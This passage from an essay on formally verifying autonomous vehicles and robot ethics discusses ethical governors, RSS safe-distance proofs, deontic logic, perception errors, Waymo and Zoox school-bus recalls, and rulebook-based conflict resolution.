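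Dennis and Fisher describe a similar check on a robot that used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. The checker covered every way two or three possible tasks could compare under each law. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which protects the robot itself, only if every alternative violated the first law, which protects humans, or the second, which requires obedience. Dennis and Fisher add that the check did not validate the preferences themselves.

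The aircraft's ranking also records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be. If the planner labels a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person as a risk to people, the agent will prefer a plan that is certain to destroy the aircraft. Almost every manoeuvre on a road carries some small risk to somebody, so either nearly all plans would get the same label or someone would have to choose a threshold below which a risk doesn't count.

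### A verified governor and the human it failed to save

Choosing the least bad option at each step does not guarantee a good outcome. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) give an example in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, although they present it as an artefact of their set-up. They studied an "ethical governor", a separate component that removes the less ethical of a robot's possible actions. Their governor simulates each action and records the outcome for every human and robot. It keeps the actions with the least severe outcomes for the humans and, among those, the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot.

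They checked the governor both on its own and in a small simulated world. On its own, it chose among four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in a hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. The checker proved that the governor implements its ranking. For example, if the governor selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.

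In the simulated world, the governor controlled a robot. The design came from earlier experiments in which small wheeled robots played every part. One tried to reach a target while others, standing in for humans, headed for a hole. The robot heading for the target always diverted a single "human". When there were two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. For model checking, Dennis and colleagues reduced the scene to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

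The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help. The researchers therefore proved, for each of the two humans, that the human does not fall in if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger.

A probabilistic model checker then calculated how often each human would fall. Human 1 never fell, while human 2 fell with probability 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target, and from there the hole blocked its way to human 2. The conditional property was still true because its condition was false in exactly the cases where human 2 fell.

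The robot did not violate its ranking either. Neither human was in recognisable danger when the robot made its first move, and the governor simulates only one action at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot predict that an action will leave only unethical options. A car with this limitation could drive too fast past a row of parked vans and then, when a child ran out, provably choose the least bad response. A proof that excluded this would have to cover sequences of actions as well as single choices.

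### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising*, a 2026 proposal by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, applies a similar ranking to AI systems in general. They want to write selected moral values as properties that a machine can check, and use them both when an AI system learns and when it acts.

The working part is a short C program. It gives protection of life a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, it starts at the highest priority and moves down until the numbers of violations differ. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth because life has a higher priority than truthfulness, so nobody has to write an exception for this case. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that the ranking doesn't decide between them.

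Drechsler and Plump give worked examples but no theorems, though some would be easy to prove. The program compares actions the way alphabetical order compares words, so its ranking can never be circular. If it selects an action that endangers life, every alternative must also endanger life or break a "hard" rule, one that takes precedence over all the ordinary priorities.

In the printed table, non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life is not. The program would therefore reject a discriminatory action that saved a life if the alternative endangered life without discriminating. The paper's examples don't show this, since the conflict there is between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, and few people would object to the result. Someone could defend rejecting the life-saving action, but I doubt that everyone who approved the table would have expected it.

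The "raising" part has much less formal support. Drechsler and Plump suggest turning the program's verdicts into training examples, but a system that has learned from correct examples can still make a wrong choice in a new case. They accept that current techniques cannot realistically verify the internals of an arbitrary large language model. A guarantee could cover the program that compares the actions, but it would extend to the system's behaviour only if the system always had to obey that program. Even then, the guarantee would depend on a correct description of each action's consequences.

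### A proof that a car causes no rear-end crash

A guarantee about crashes requires a model of how cars move, which the proofs about rankings don't include. The best-known proposal of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. They estimate that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

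"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" aims to prove that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It doesn't try to prove that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. The proof requires a definition of causing a crash, which the paper bases on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. The paper expresses this duty in five rules: don't hit someone from behind; don't cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

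For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for a bad case in which the front car brakes at its assumed maximum rate b_f, while the rear car accelerates at a rate a until it responds and then brakes at only its assumed minimum rate b_r. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

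Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 38.5 metres, and the safe gap falls to about 24 metres.

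The proof that this gap is enough works by induction over time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. From that moment, the rear car must respond properly, which means accelerating at no more than a during the response time and then braking at b_r or harder until the danger has passed or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off. If the car starts in a situation that isn't dangerous, no crash can happen before the situation becomes dangerous, and when it does, the formula guarantees that the proper response leaves enough room. The situation then stops being dangerous, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

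The proof holds for a gap of 43 metres and for one of 24, each under its own braking assumption. Someone has to choose the assumption, which means trading safety against traffic flow. At this speed, 43 metres is a headway of more than two seconds, and many drivers would cut into a gap that long. With 24 metres, traffic flows more freely but the margin is thin. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost 3 metres sooner, and a rear car that follows all the rules can hit it. If the road is wet and the rear car manages only 4 m/s², it needs about 19 metres more than it has.

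Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that if drivers had to assume the car ahead could brake without limit, they would have to treat it as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. They argue that regulation should fix the parameter values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. This seems right to me, and it means that part of the moral content of RSS is in parameters that the theorem takes as given.

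The need for a proof also influenced the duties. RSS considers the other cars one at a time, calculates the limit each one places on the automated car's acceleration, and applies the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. Many drivers would think it considerate to make room in this way if they could. But that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the inductive proof, which relies on pairs of cars, would no longer work. RSS leaves it out of the proper response at least partly to keep the mathematics simpler.

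The basic proof covers a single lane in which nobody reverses, and the paper extends the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Other researchers have verified part of the approach with software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars following the model do not collide in the direction of travel. The researchers then translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

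A system like AUTO-DISCERN could use d in place of the fixed 10 in its exception to accelerating. For a stationary object, a speed of 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s², d is about 24 metres. This is 3 metres more than the earlier figure because the car may accelerate for half a second before it responds. For the theorem to apply, the program would also have to select braking in time in every dangerous situation, which is demanding for a system that checks the road once a second.

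### Putting "ought" into the logic

RSS turns its rules into equations of motion. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) wanted to treat the rules as obligations and find out what else follows from them. They argue that temporal logic alone can't do this. In temporal logic, "p holds at every step" implies that p holds now. If the same operator were used for "ought", whatever ought to happen would happen. A driver who broke a rule would then create a contradiction, from which every statement follows, so the logic couldn't be used to work out what the driver should do next.

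Temporal logic was adequate for the property about entering a junction on red, where the only question was whether the car ever does so. It is harder to use for deriving what a car ought to do after it has done something wrong. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car is behind a slower one and could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. It ought to stay in its lane, but if it pulls out anyway, it ought to return quickly. With temporal logic, a designer has to think of the second rule and write it separately.

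Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), which John Horty developed. It is a deontic logic, a logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It represents time as a tree that branches into possible futures, and it derives obligations as follows:

1. Every complete future has a numerical value.
2. An action is the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it.
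3. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the other agents do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
4. The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

In the overtaking example, suppose every future in which the car stays behind has a higher value than every future in which it pulls out. Staying is then the only optimal action, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it then ought to return within two steps, because the futures in which it does so have higher values than those in which it remains in the oncoming lane. This second obligation follows from the values, so nobody has to write it as a separate rule.

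The obligations are only as good as the values somebody assigned, though. The logic also treats as an obligation anything that all the optimal futures have in common. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention a limit on the motor's energy consumption, which could become obligatory even if nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

### What follows from the RSS rules

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) revise and extend the analysis. They leave out the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents, which they consider too vague to formalise, but even the simple rules can be interpreted in several ways.

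"Do not hit someone from behind" could mean that the car ought to ensure that no such collision happens. Over a long stretch of driving, hardly any single action can guarantee this, because other drivers may do anything, so the car would repeatedly break the rule in a trivial way. The rule could instead mean that the car ought not to deliberately ensure a collision. The car can satisfy this version as long as its action leaves some collision-free future possible. Even forcing its way into a tiny gap may therefore be allowed, since this makes a crash likely but not certain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a lower-level controller could then prevent collisions, but much of the safety would depend on a component outside the rule.

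They also formalise a remark in the RSS paper that a car shouldn't have to wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. In 2020 they wrote this as an obligation not to wait. In 2021 they wrote the same remark as a permission, so that a car may drive assertively but doesn't have to. A car that waits could be breaking a rule in the 2020 version but not in the 2021 version.

A natural way to formalise the rule about right of way is that a car ought not to proceed unless everyone else yields. This is equivalent to "either the car doesn't proceed, or everyone else yields". If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding, only the second half can be true, so it follows in DAU that the car ought to make everyone else yield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable. They replace the rule with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed", and add an obligation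 on the drivers as a group to grant someone right of way, since otherwise traffic would come to a standstill.

I don't think the replacement fully solves the problem. It is equivalent to "either the car has right of way, or it doesn't proceed". By the same theorem, a sliding car is then obligated to see to it that it has right of way, which is hardly more reasonable. A way to excuse a driver who has lost control seems to be missing.

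The other undesirable consequence Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identify is that RSS, as they interpret it, allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. RSS considers cars in pairs, so it makes a car responsible only for collisions between itself and someone else. But a driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car may then run into the second. They interpret the RSS position as allowing a car not to refrain from bringing about such an accident, and in DAU, failing to refrain from something one could have avoided is equivalent to doing it.

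The worry is reasonable, but the derivation gives it only limited support. In the logic, a driver brings about an accident by choosing an action after which the accident is certain. Drivers who facilitate accidents usually only make them more likely, which the formula doesn't cover. The RSS rule about avoiding accidents where possible might also forbid some of these cases, but the formalisation leaves out that rule and one other. The result shows a gap in the rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised, but not necessarily in RSS as a whole.

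They also built a model checker for DAU. It finds the optimal actions in a model of the car and tests whether all of them guarantee a given property. If they do, the car has an obligation to ensure that property, but showing that its controller meets the obligation requires a separate proof. The result also depends on how one values a whole future. In one of their examples, the value is the shortest time to collision at any point, so the best futures are those in which the car never comes close to hitting anything. Adding up positive scores over an endless journey would instead give every future infinite value, and the car would have no obligation to prefer any of them.

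## How sensor data become facts, and what the guarantee assumes

The proofs about driving rules, ethical rankings and safe distances all start from a description of the scene. RSS needs the speed of the car in front, and AUTO-DISCERN needs a list of the objects on the road. For AUTO-DISCERN's tests on real recordings, people wrote that list by hand. In actual driving, software has to produce the list from sensor readings, and any mistake in the list becomes a premise of the proof.

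### From a motorcycle to a line of code

Take the earlier example of a car in lane 2 with a wooden crate 15 metres ahead, and put a motorcycle in lane 1, 6 metres away. A camera records its image. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, measures its shape and distance, and radar measures how fast it is approaching. Software might turn these readings into a fact as follows:

1. A neural network draws a box around part of the image and gives it a label and a score, such as "motorcycle, 0.83".
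2. The software matches the box with the lidar reflections from the same direction to get a distance.
3. It links the object to detections in earlier frames and estimates its speed.
4. It compares the object's position with a map or with the lane markings, and assigns the object to lane 1.
5. It predicts the object's path over the next few seconds.
6. If the score is above a threshold, it writes a fact such as `in_lane(motorcycle, 1, 6)`.

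Kothawade and colleagues sketch a simpler version in which a deep learning system labels the objects in a camera image, and the labels and coordinates become the program's facts.

The last step discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.83 and 0.99 produce the same fact, and a score of 0.45 produces none. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed motorcycles but more false detections from shadows and reflections. The logic program never receives the score, so a proof about the program cannot show whether the threshold is sensible.

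Each step can fail, with a different effect on the rules:

| Error | What the rules receive | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No fact about the motorcycle | Lane 1 counts as clear |
| Misclassified | A plastic bag in lane 1 | The rules ignore it as harmless |
| Misplaced | A motorcycle 16 metres away | Lane 1 counts as clear for 10 metres |
| Mispredicted | A motorcycle about to turn off | The rules find no crossing paths |

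Errors like these occur in practice. Kothawade and colleagues mention that a small piece of tape can make a learned system read a speed limit of 35 as 85. On 8 May 2025, a person on an e-scooter hit a stationary robotaxi operated by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the person. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to software that could stop detecting someone lying right next to a stopped or very slow car. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. A rule against setting off with a person beside the car would not have prevented this, because the program would have had no fact about the person.

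An accurate description can also leave out what matters. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* records that the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. A correct list of everything visible a moment earlier might not have included the child.

Some failures happen even when perception works correctly. Waymo recalled software in May 2026 because a car on a higher-speed road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A proof about the decision rules could in principle catch this kind of fault, because the error is in how the car responds to the flooding it has detected.

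### The missed motorcyclist

This program treats the left lane roughly as AUTO-DISCERN does:

```
obstacle_ahead.
in_lane(motorcycle, 1, 6).
left_blocked :- in_lane(O, 1, D), D < 10.
left_clear   :- not left_blocked.
change_left  :- obstacle_ahead, left_clear.
```

The motorcycle is within 10 metres, so the third line yields `left_blocked`. The fourth line then fails, and the program cannot derive `change_left`.

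If the camera misses the motorcycle, the second line is absent and nothing yields `left_blocked`. Then `not left_blocked` succeeds, `left_clear` follows, and the program derives `change_left`. Every step of the proof is valid, but the car moves into the motorcyclist's lane because negation as failure treats a lane with no detected vehicle as clear. The short trace that Kothawade and colleagues print for a merge contains the phrase "there is no evidence that" four times, and the conclusion that the lane is clear depends on it.

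One can even prove a general guarantee about this program, and the guarantee survives the accident:

- **Proved:** if the program selects `change_left`, its facts place no object within 10 metres in lane 1.
- **Wanted:** if the program selects `change_left`, there is no object within 10 metres in lane 1.
- **Needed to get from one to the other:** the facts include every object within 10 metres in lane 1.

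The third statement is about cameras, neural networks and weather, so no amount of reasoning about the rules will establish it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rules are perfect, the car makes one decision a second, and one decision in 100,000 relies on a wrong fact that matters for safety. The car would then rely on such a fact about once every 28 hours of driving, and the quality of the rules would not affect this rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would do so about 1,080 times a day. Most of these errors would do no harm, since a missed motorcycle is dangerous only if the car is about to enter its lane and the error lasts long enough. But to meet the target of one fatality per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss, no more than about one error in 36 million could lead to a death.

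### Requiring evidence of an empty lane

The cautious alternative to negation as failure is to demand positive evidence. In this program, the fourth line would become:

```
left_clear :- seen_empty(1, 10).
```

The perception software would write `seen_empty(1, 10)` only when its sensors had observed bare road along the relevant 10 metres of lane 1. If dirt covered the lidar or a van blocked its view, the software would not write that fact, and the car would stay in its lane. Failing to recognise the motorcycle would no longer be enough to cause a lane change. The software would have to report bare road where the motorcycle was, which can still happen but should be rarer.

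The cautious rule will sometimes stop the car from entering a clear lane. Suppose the original rule lets the car enter a blocked lane once in 100,000 requests and the cautious rule does so once in a million, but the cautious rule also keeps the car out of one clear lane in 50. Over a million requests, the cautious rule prevents 9 dangerous lane changes and causes about 20,000 needless refusals, or roughly 2,200 for each dangerous change. Many refusals would delay the car by only a second. But if there is a crate ahead, a refusal means braking, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut had a similar drawback.

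Removing `not` from a rule does not automatically make it cautious. AUTO-DISCERN's braking rule requires positive evidence of an object ahead within stopping distance, so the car doesn't brake if the cameras miss the object. To tell whether a rule is cautious, one has to check what the car does when a fact is missing. A fully cautious program would need evidence of empty road to keep moving, and it would stop whenever spray or low sun spoiled the view. Validation has to address how much needless stopping to accept, since a proof can be equally valid for either version of the rule.

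### Cross-checks and memory

Kothawade and colleagues suggest using commonsense rules to catch perception errors. One rule takes the lower of the posted speed limit and a reasonable limit for the surroundings. If the camera reads 85 in a city where 35 is reasonable, the car keeps to 35. The rule guarantees that a misread sign can't push the car above the reasonable limit. It doesn't help with the opposite mistake. If the camera misreads a motorway sign as 35, the car would slow to 35.

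Another rule responds to a failure in which a reflection on a barrier apparently confused a Tesla's camera, while the car's radar detected the barrier correctly. The rule gives the distance sensor priority and supports a move to the right when something on the left is too close. This resolves the disagreement between the sensors, but it helps only when the distance sensor is correct.

For the motorcyclist, a programmer could make the lane count as blocked if either the camera or the radar reports something, though a false alarm from either sensor would then block it too. Suppose the camera misses one motorcycle in 1,000 and the radar one in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only one in 100,000. But if a van hides one motorcycle in 10,000 from both, they both miss at least ten times as many. Cross-checks are most valuable when the sensors fail for different reasons. Waymo's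 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes this case for combining three sensors: lidar measures geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog and dust.

Memory can fill some of the gaps. Suchan and colleagues' system predicts where each known object should appear next and matches the predictions with new detections. When a cyclist's detection is missing, the ASP program searches for an event that would explain it, such as the cyclist passing behind a car or the detector failing, and can then keep the cyclist in the scene description. This protects people the system has already detected, but not a motorcyclist it has never detected.

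### Checking the planned path while driving

Online verification checks each planned manoeuvre just before the car carries it out. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues described an influential version in 2020, in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. It works roughly like this:

1. A planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path for the next few seconds.
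2. The verifier calculates every position that each other road user could reach in that time while obeying the traffic rules.
3. It checks that the car's path avoids all those positions.
4. It looks for a fallback manoeuvre that would bring the car from the end of the checked stretch to a safe state, such as standing still.
5. If both checks succeed, the car follows the new path. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the last successful check.

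Suppose a motorcycle is travelling at 15 m/s and could brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². In two seconds it could travel anywhere from 14 to 38 metres. The verifier makes the car avoid that whole stretch, whereas a planner that relied on the most likely outcome would expect the motorcycle to be 30 metres further on. A wrong guess about the rider's intentions is then harmless, as long as the rider stays within the assumed limits.

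In tests on recorded city traffic, Pek and colleagues' car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. This result is much stronger than a proof about one frame, because it covers motion and does not depend on the planner being correct. But the verifier calculates reachable positions only for the road users on its list, so if the list omits the motorcyclist, the verifier will approve the lane change.

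A verifier could assume that a person may be standing behind every obstacle. To stop for a child who appears 4 metres ahead, a car with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² can't be going faster than about 17 km/h. That might be a reasonable speed past double-parked cars outside a school, but applying the same assumption everywhere would make the car drive very slowly on most city streets.

### Bounding the error rate

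If nobody can prove that the facts are right, perhaps one can show that they are rarely wrong. Consider the probability of harm in a single decision:

P(harm) ≤ P(a safety-relevant fact is wrong) + P(harm, given correct facts)

At best, a proof about the rules reduces the last term to zero, and testing has to limit the other term, perception error. If a perception system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 decisions would therefore take about 300,000 error-free decisions, or 83 hours at one per second. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 830,000 hours, which is 95 years of non-stop driving by one car or about 12 days by a fleet of 3,000.

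Accumulating the hours is the easier part for a large fleet. Someone also has to know the correct facts for every trial, and successive frames of the same street are far from independent. The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, which is another reason to limit the operational design domain. The bound is also an average, so a system that misses one safety-relevant object in 100,000 overall could still miss motorcyclists at night in the rain much more often.

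Runtime monitors can detect some errors that testing didn't reveal. Klampfl and Wotawa (2024), in *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation*, used ASP to monitor a simulated driving system and to detect and explain violations. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for removing space debris, with 20 requirements, whose monitors detected deliberately injected faults. Physical tests also showed that the hardware couldn't meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. However, if a motorcyclist is missing from the facts that the decision rules use, a monitor that reads the same facts won't detect the omission. It needs another source of information that contradicts them.

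### Rules over learned planners in today's robotaxis

The checking part of online verification can sit between a learned planner and the car's controls, as a rule layer that accepts or rejects each path the planner proposes. Any property proved about the layer applies to the car's behaviour, provided the planner can't bypass the layer, a safe alternative always exists, and the layer receives correct facts. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's system, by contrast, the logic only guides the network and cannot stop a bad path.

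Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off: symbolic systems are often easier to verify, while learned systems typically scale better. Rule layers appeal to engineers because combining one with a learned planner gives a company the planner's skill and a smaller component to analyse.

Waymo uses a similar arrangement. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a neural network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other descriptions of the scene. A vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, handles rare situations such as a burning vehicle. Another network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car, and a separate validation layer checks the paths. The August 2026 post adds that this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

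Waymo also calls the checking layer "AI-based" and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The checker therefore isn't simply a set of written rules that someone could prove theorems about. It also isn't clearly independent of the planner, because the network that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. Waymo has a practical reason for wanting a check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, pointed out that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh".

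Zoox's design is more directly relevant to the missed motorcyclist. Its main software handles localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. In a description of its safety case, Zoox (2026) explains that an extra collision check uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned path is safe or to intervene. If the main system misses a motorcycle, this check may still detect it. The benefit depends on how often both fail together, as with two sensors.

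Waymo and Zoox base their public cases on crash rates, measured or estimated, rather than on a formal guarantee. Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and by August 2026 they had driven over 200 million miles without a driver. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox estimates how many miles its cars travel per collision, injury and death, and had 3 million miles of its own driving to compare with those estimates. These figures include the effects of perception errors, which proofs about rules leave out. But they describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the checking layers contribute.

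### The school-bus cases

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Few traffic rules are easier to write down:

```
stay_stopped :- bus_signals_on.
```

Waymo's cars nevertheless passed stopped school buses repeatedly. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one case in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street, passing close to children leaving the bus, and turning left around the front of it. The regulator asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant could use to decide to proceed past a stopped school bus, which was in effect a request for the specification.

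Waymo's cars are supposed to stop for school buses and to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo traced one set of failures to a conflict between these aims. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over remaining stopped.

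The cars were already yielding to the bus, so the fault doesn't seem to have come from failing to detect it. A proof might have caught the fault if the decision logic had consisted of written rules. Trying to prove that a car never sets off while the signals are active would have produced a counterexample in which the car also counts as an obstruction. With the fix, the right decision no longer depends on correctly predicting what the bus intends to do.

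A different failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

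The one-line rule would have led to the same mistake, because it applies only if `bus_signals_on` is among the facts, and the assistant's answer removed that fact. Consulting a human does not remove the dependence on perception, because the human's answer is another input that can be wrong. A programmer could require the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors and the assistant disagree, but the car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus until somebody overruled it.

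In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it.

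## What the system does when rules conflict

A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The opposite lane is empty. The car could pass within its own lane, which leaves the cyclist too little space; cross the line to give the cyclist more room, which breaks the rule about the line; or stay behind, which delays the passenger. Even if the perception software describes this scene perfectly, the decision software still needs a way to choose between these options.

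Waymo's school-bus update settled a similar conflict by putting one aim above another. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) had already considered a lane with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other, where the law forbids overtaking. It proposed giving driverless vehicles enough reasoning ability to relax the traffic rules so that they wouldn't get stuck in such places.

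### Ranking trajectories with a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues from nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, present a more general method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, zero or above. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene.

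The function used to score violations of a rule matters most when the car has to break that rule. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding, a car that must speed for a moment cannot improve its score by slowing down again. If the rule returns the time spent above the limit, the car will keep that time short. The system rules out no outcome in advance, because sometimes every outcome is bad and the car must still pick one.

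A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order, which is a priority relation that may have gaps. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave them unranked. Trajectories are then compared as follows:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, some higher-priority rule is one that x violates less.

For the cyclist, suppose that one rule requires a clearance of 1.5 metres, another forbids crossing the line and a third measures lost time:

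| Option | Clearance (m too close) | Line (m across) | Progress (s lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1.1 m | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The car has three options, and each breaks exactly one rule. Waiting breaks the progress rule, crossing breaks the line rule, and the close pass breaks the clearance rule. A full ranking of the rules therefore always selects the option that breaks the lowest-ranked one. If clearance ranks highest, then the line, then progress, the car waits. If progress ranks above the line instead, with clearance still highest, the car crosses.

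If clearance ranks highest but the line and progress rules are not ranked against each other, the close pass is still worse than both alternatives. But waiting is worse on progress, crossing is worse on the line, and no higher-priority rule separates them, so the rulebook doesn't determine which is better.

Censi and colleagues give a similar example with a stationary obstacle, in which clearance and lane keeping are unranked. They then ranked the two rules each way and ran their planner for a Renault Zoe. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, but with lane keeping first, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer to the obstacle.

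The gaps in a rulebook's priorities are deliberate. A public authority could set the most important priorities, and each manufacturer could settle the rest. Two results support this division of labour. First, the comparison never goes in a circle, so a car can't prefer waiting to crossing, crossing to passing close, and passing close to waiting. Second, filling a gap or adding a new rule below all the existing ones never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers extend it in these ways without overturning its strict preferences.

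These guarantees would hold equally for a rulebook that ranked comfort first and human safety last. People still have to choose the order and fill every gap that could leave a car without a decision. nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open for discussion. They think regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate. The same framework can rank the outcomes of unavoidable crashes, where the choice of order matters more.

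### How much delay justifies how much line

Strict priority can make the car drive in a way few people would. If not crossing the line ranks above making progress, the car waits whether the delay is 40 seconds or 40 minutes, and whether passing would take it one centimetre over the line or 40.

One remedy is to split the progress rule in two. A rule against delays of more than two minutes could rank above the rule against crossing the line, with a rule against shorter delays still below it. The car would then wait through a 40-second delay, but cross the line if the predicted delay were five minutes.

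Another remedy is to give the line and progress rules equal rank, which in the rulebook framework allows their scores to be added. If each second of delay counts as c metres across the line, waiting scores 40c and crossing scores 0.4. The car crosses if a second of delay counts for more than a centimetre (c > 0.01). In another of nuTonomy's planning experiments, a constant of this kind determined where the car changed lanes before a junction.

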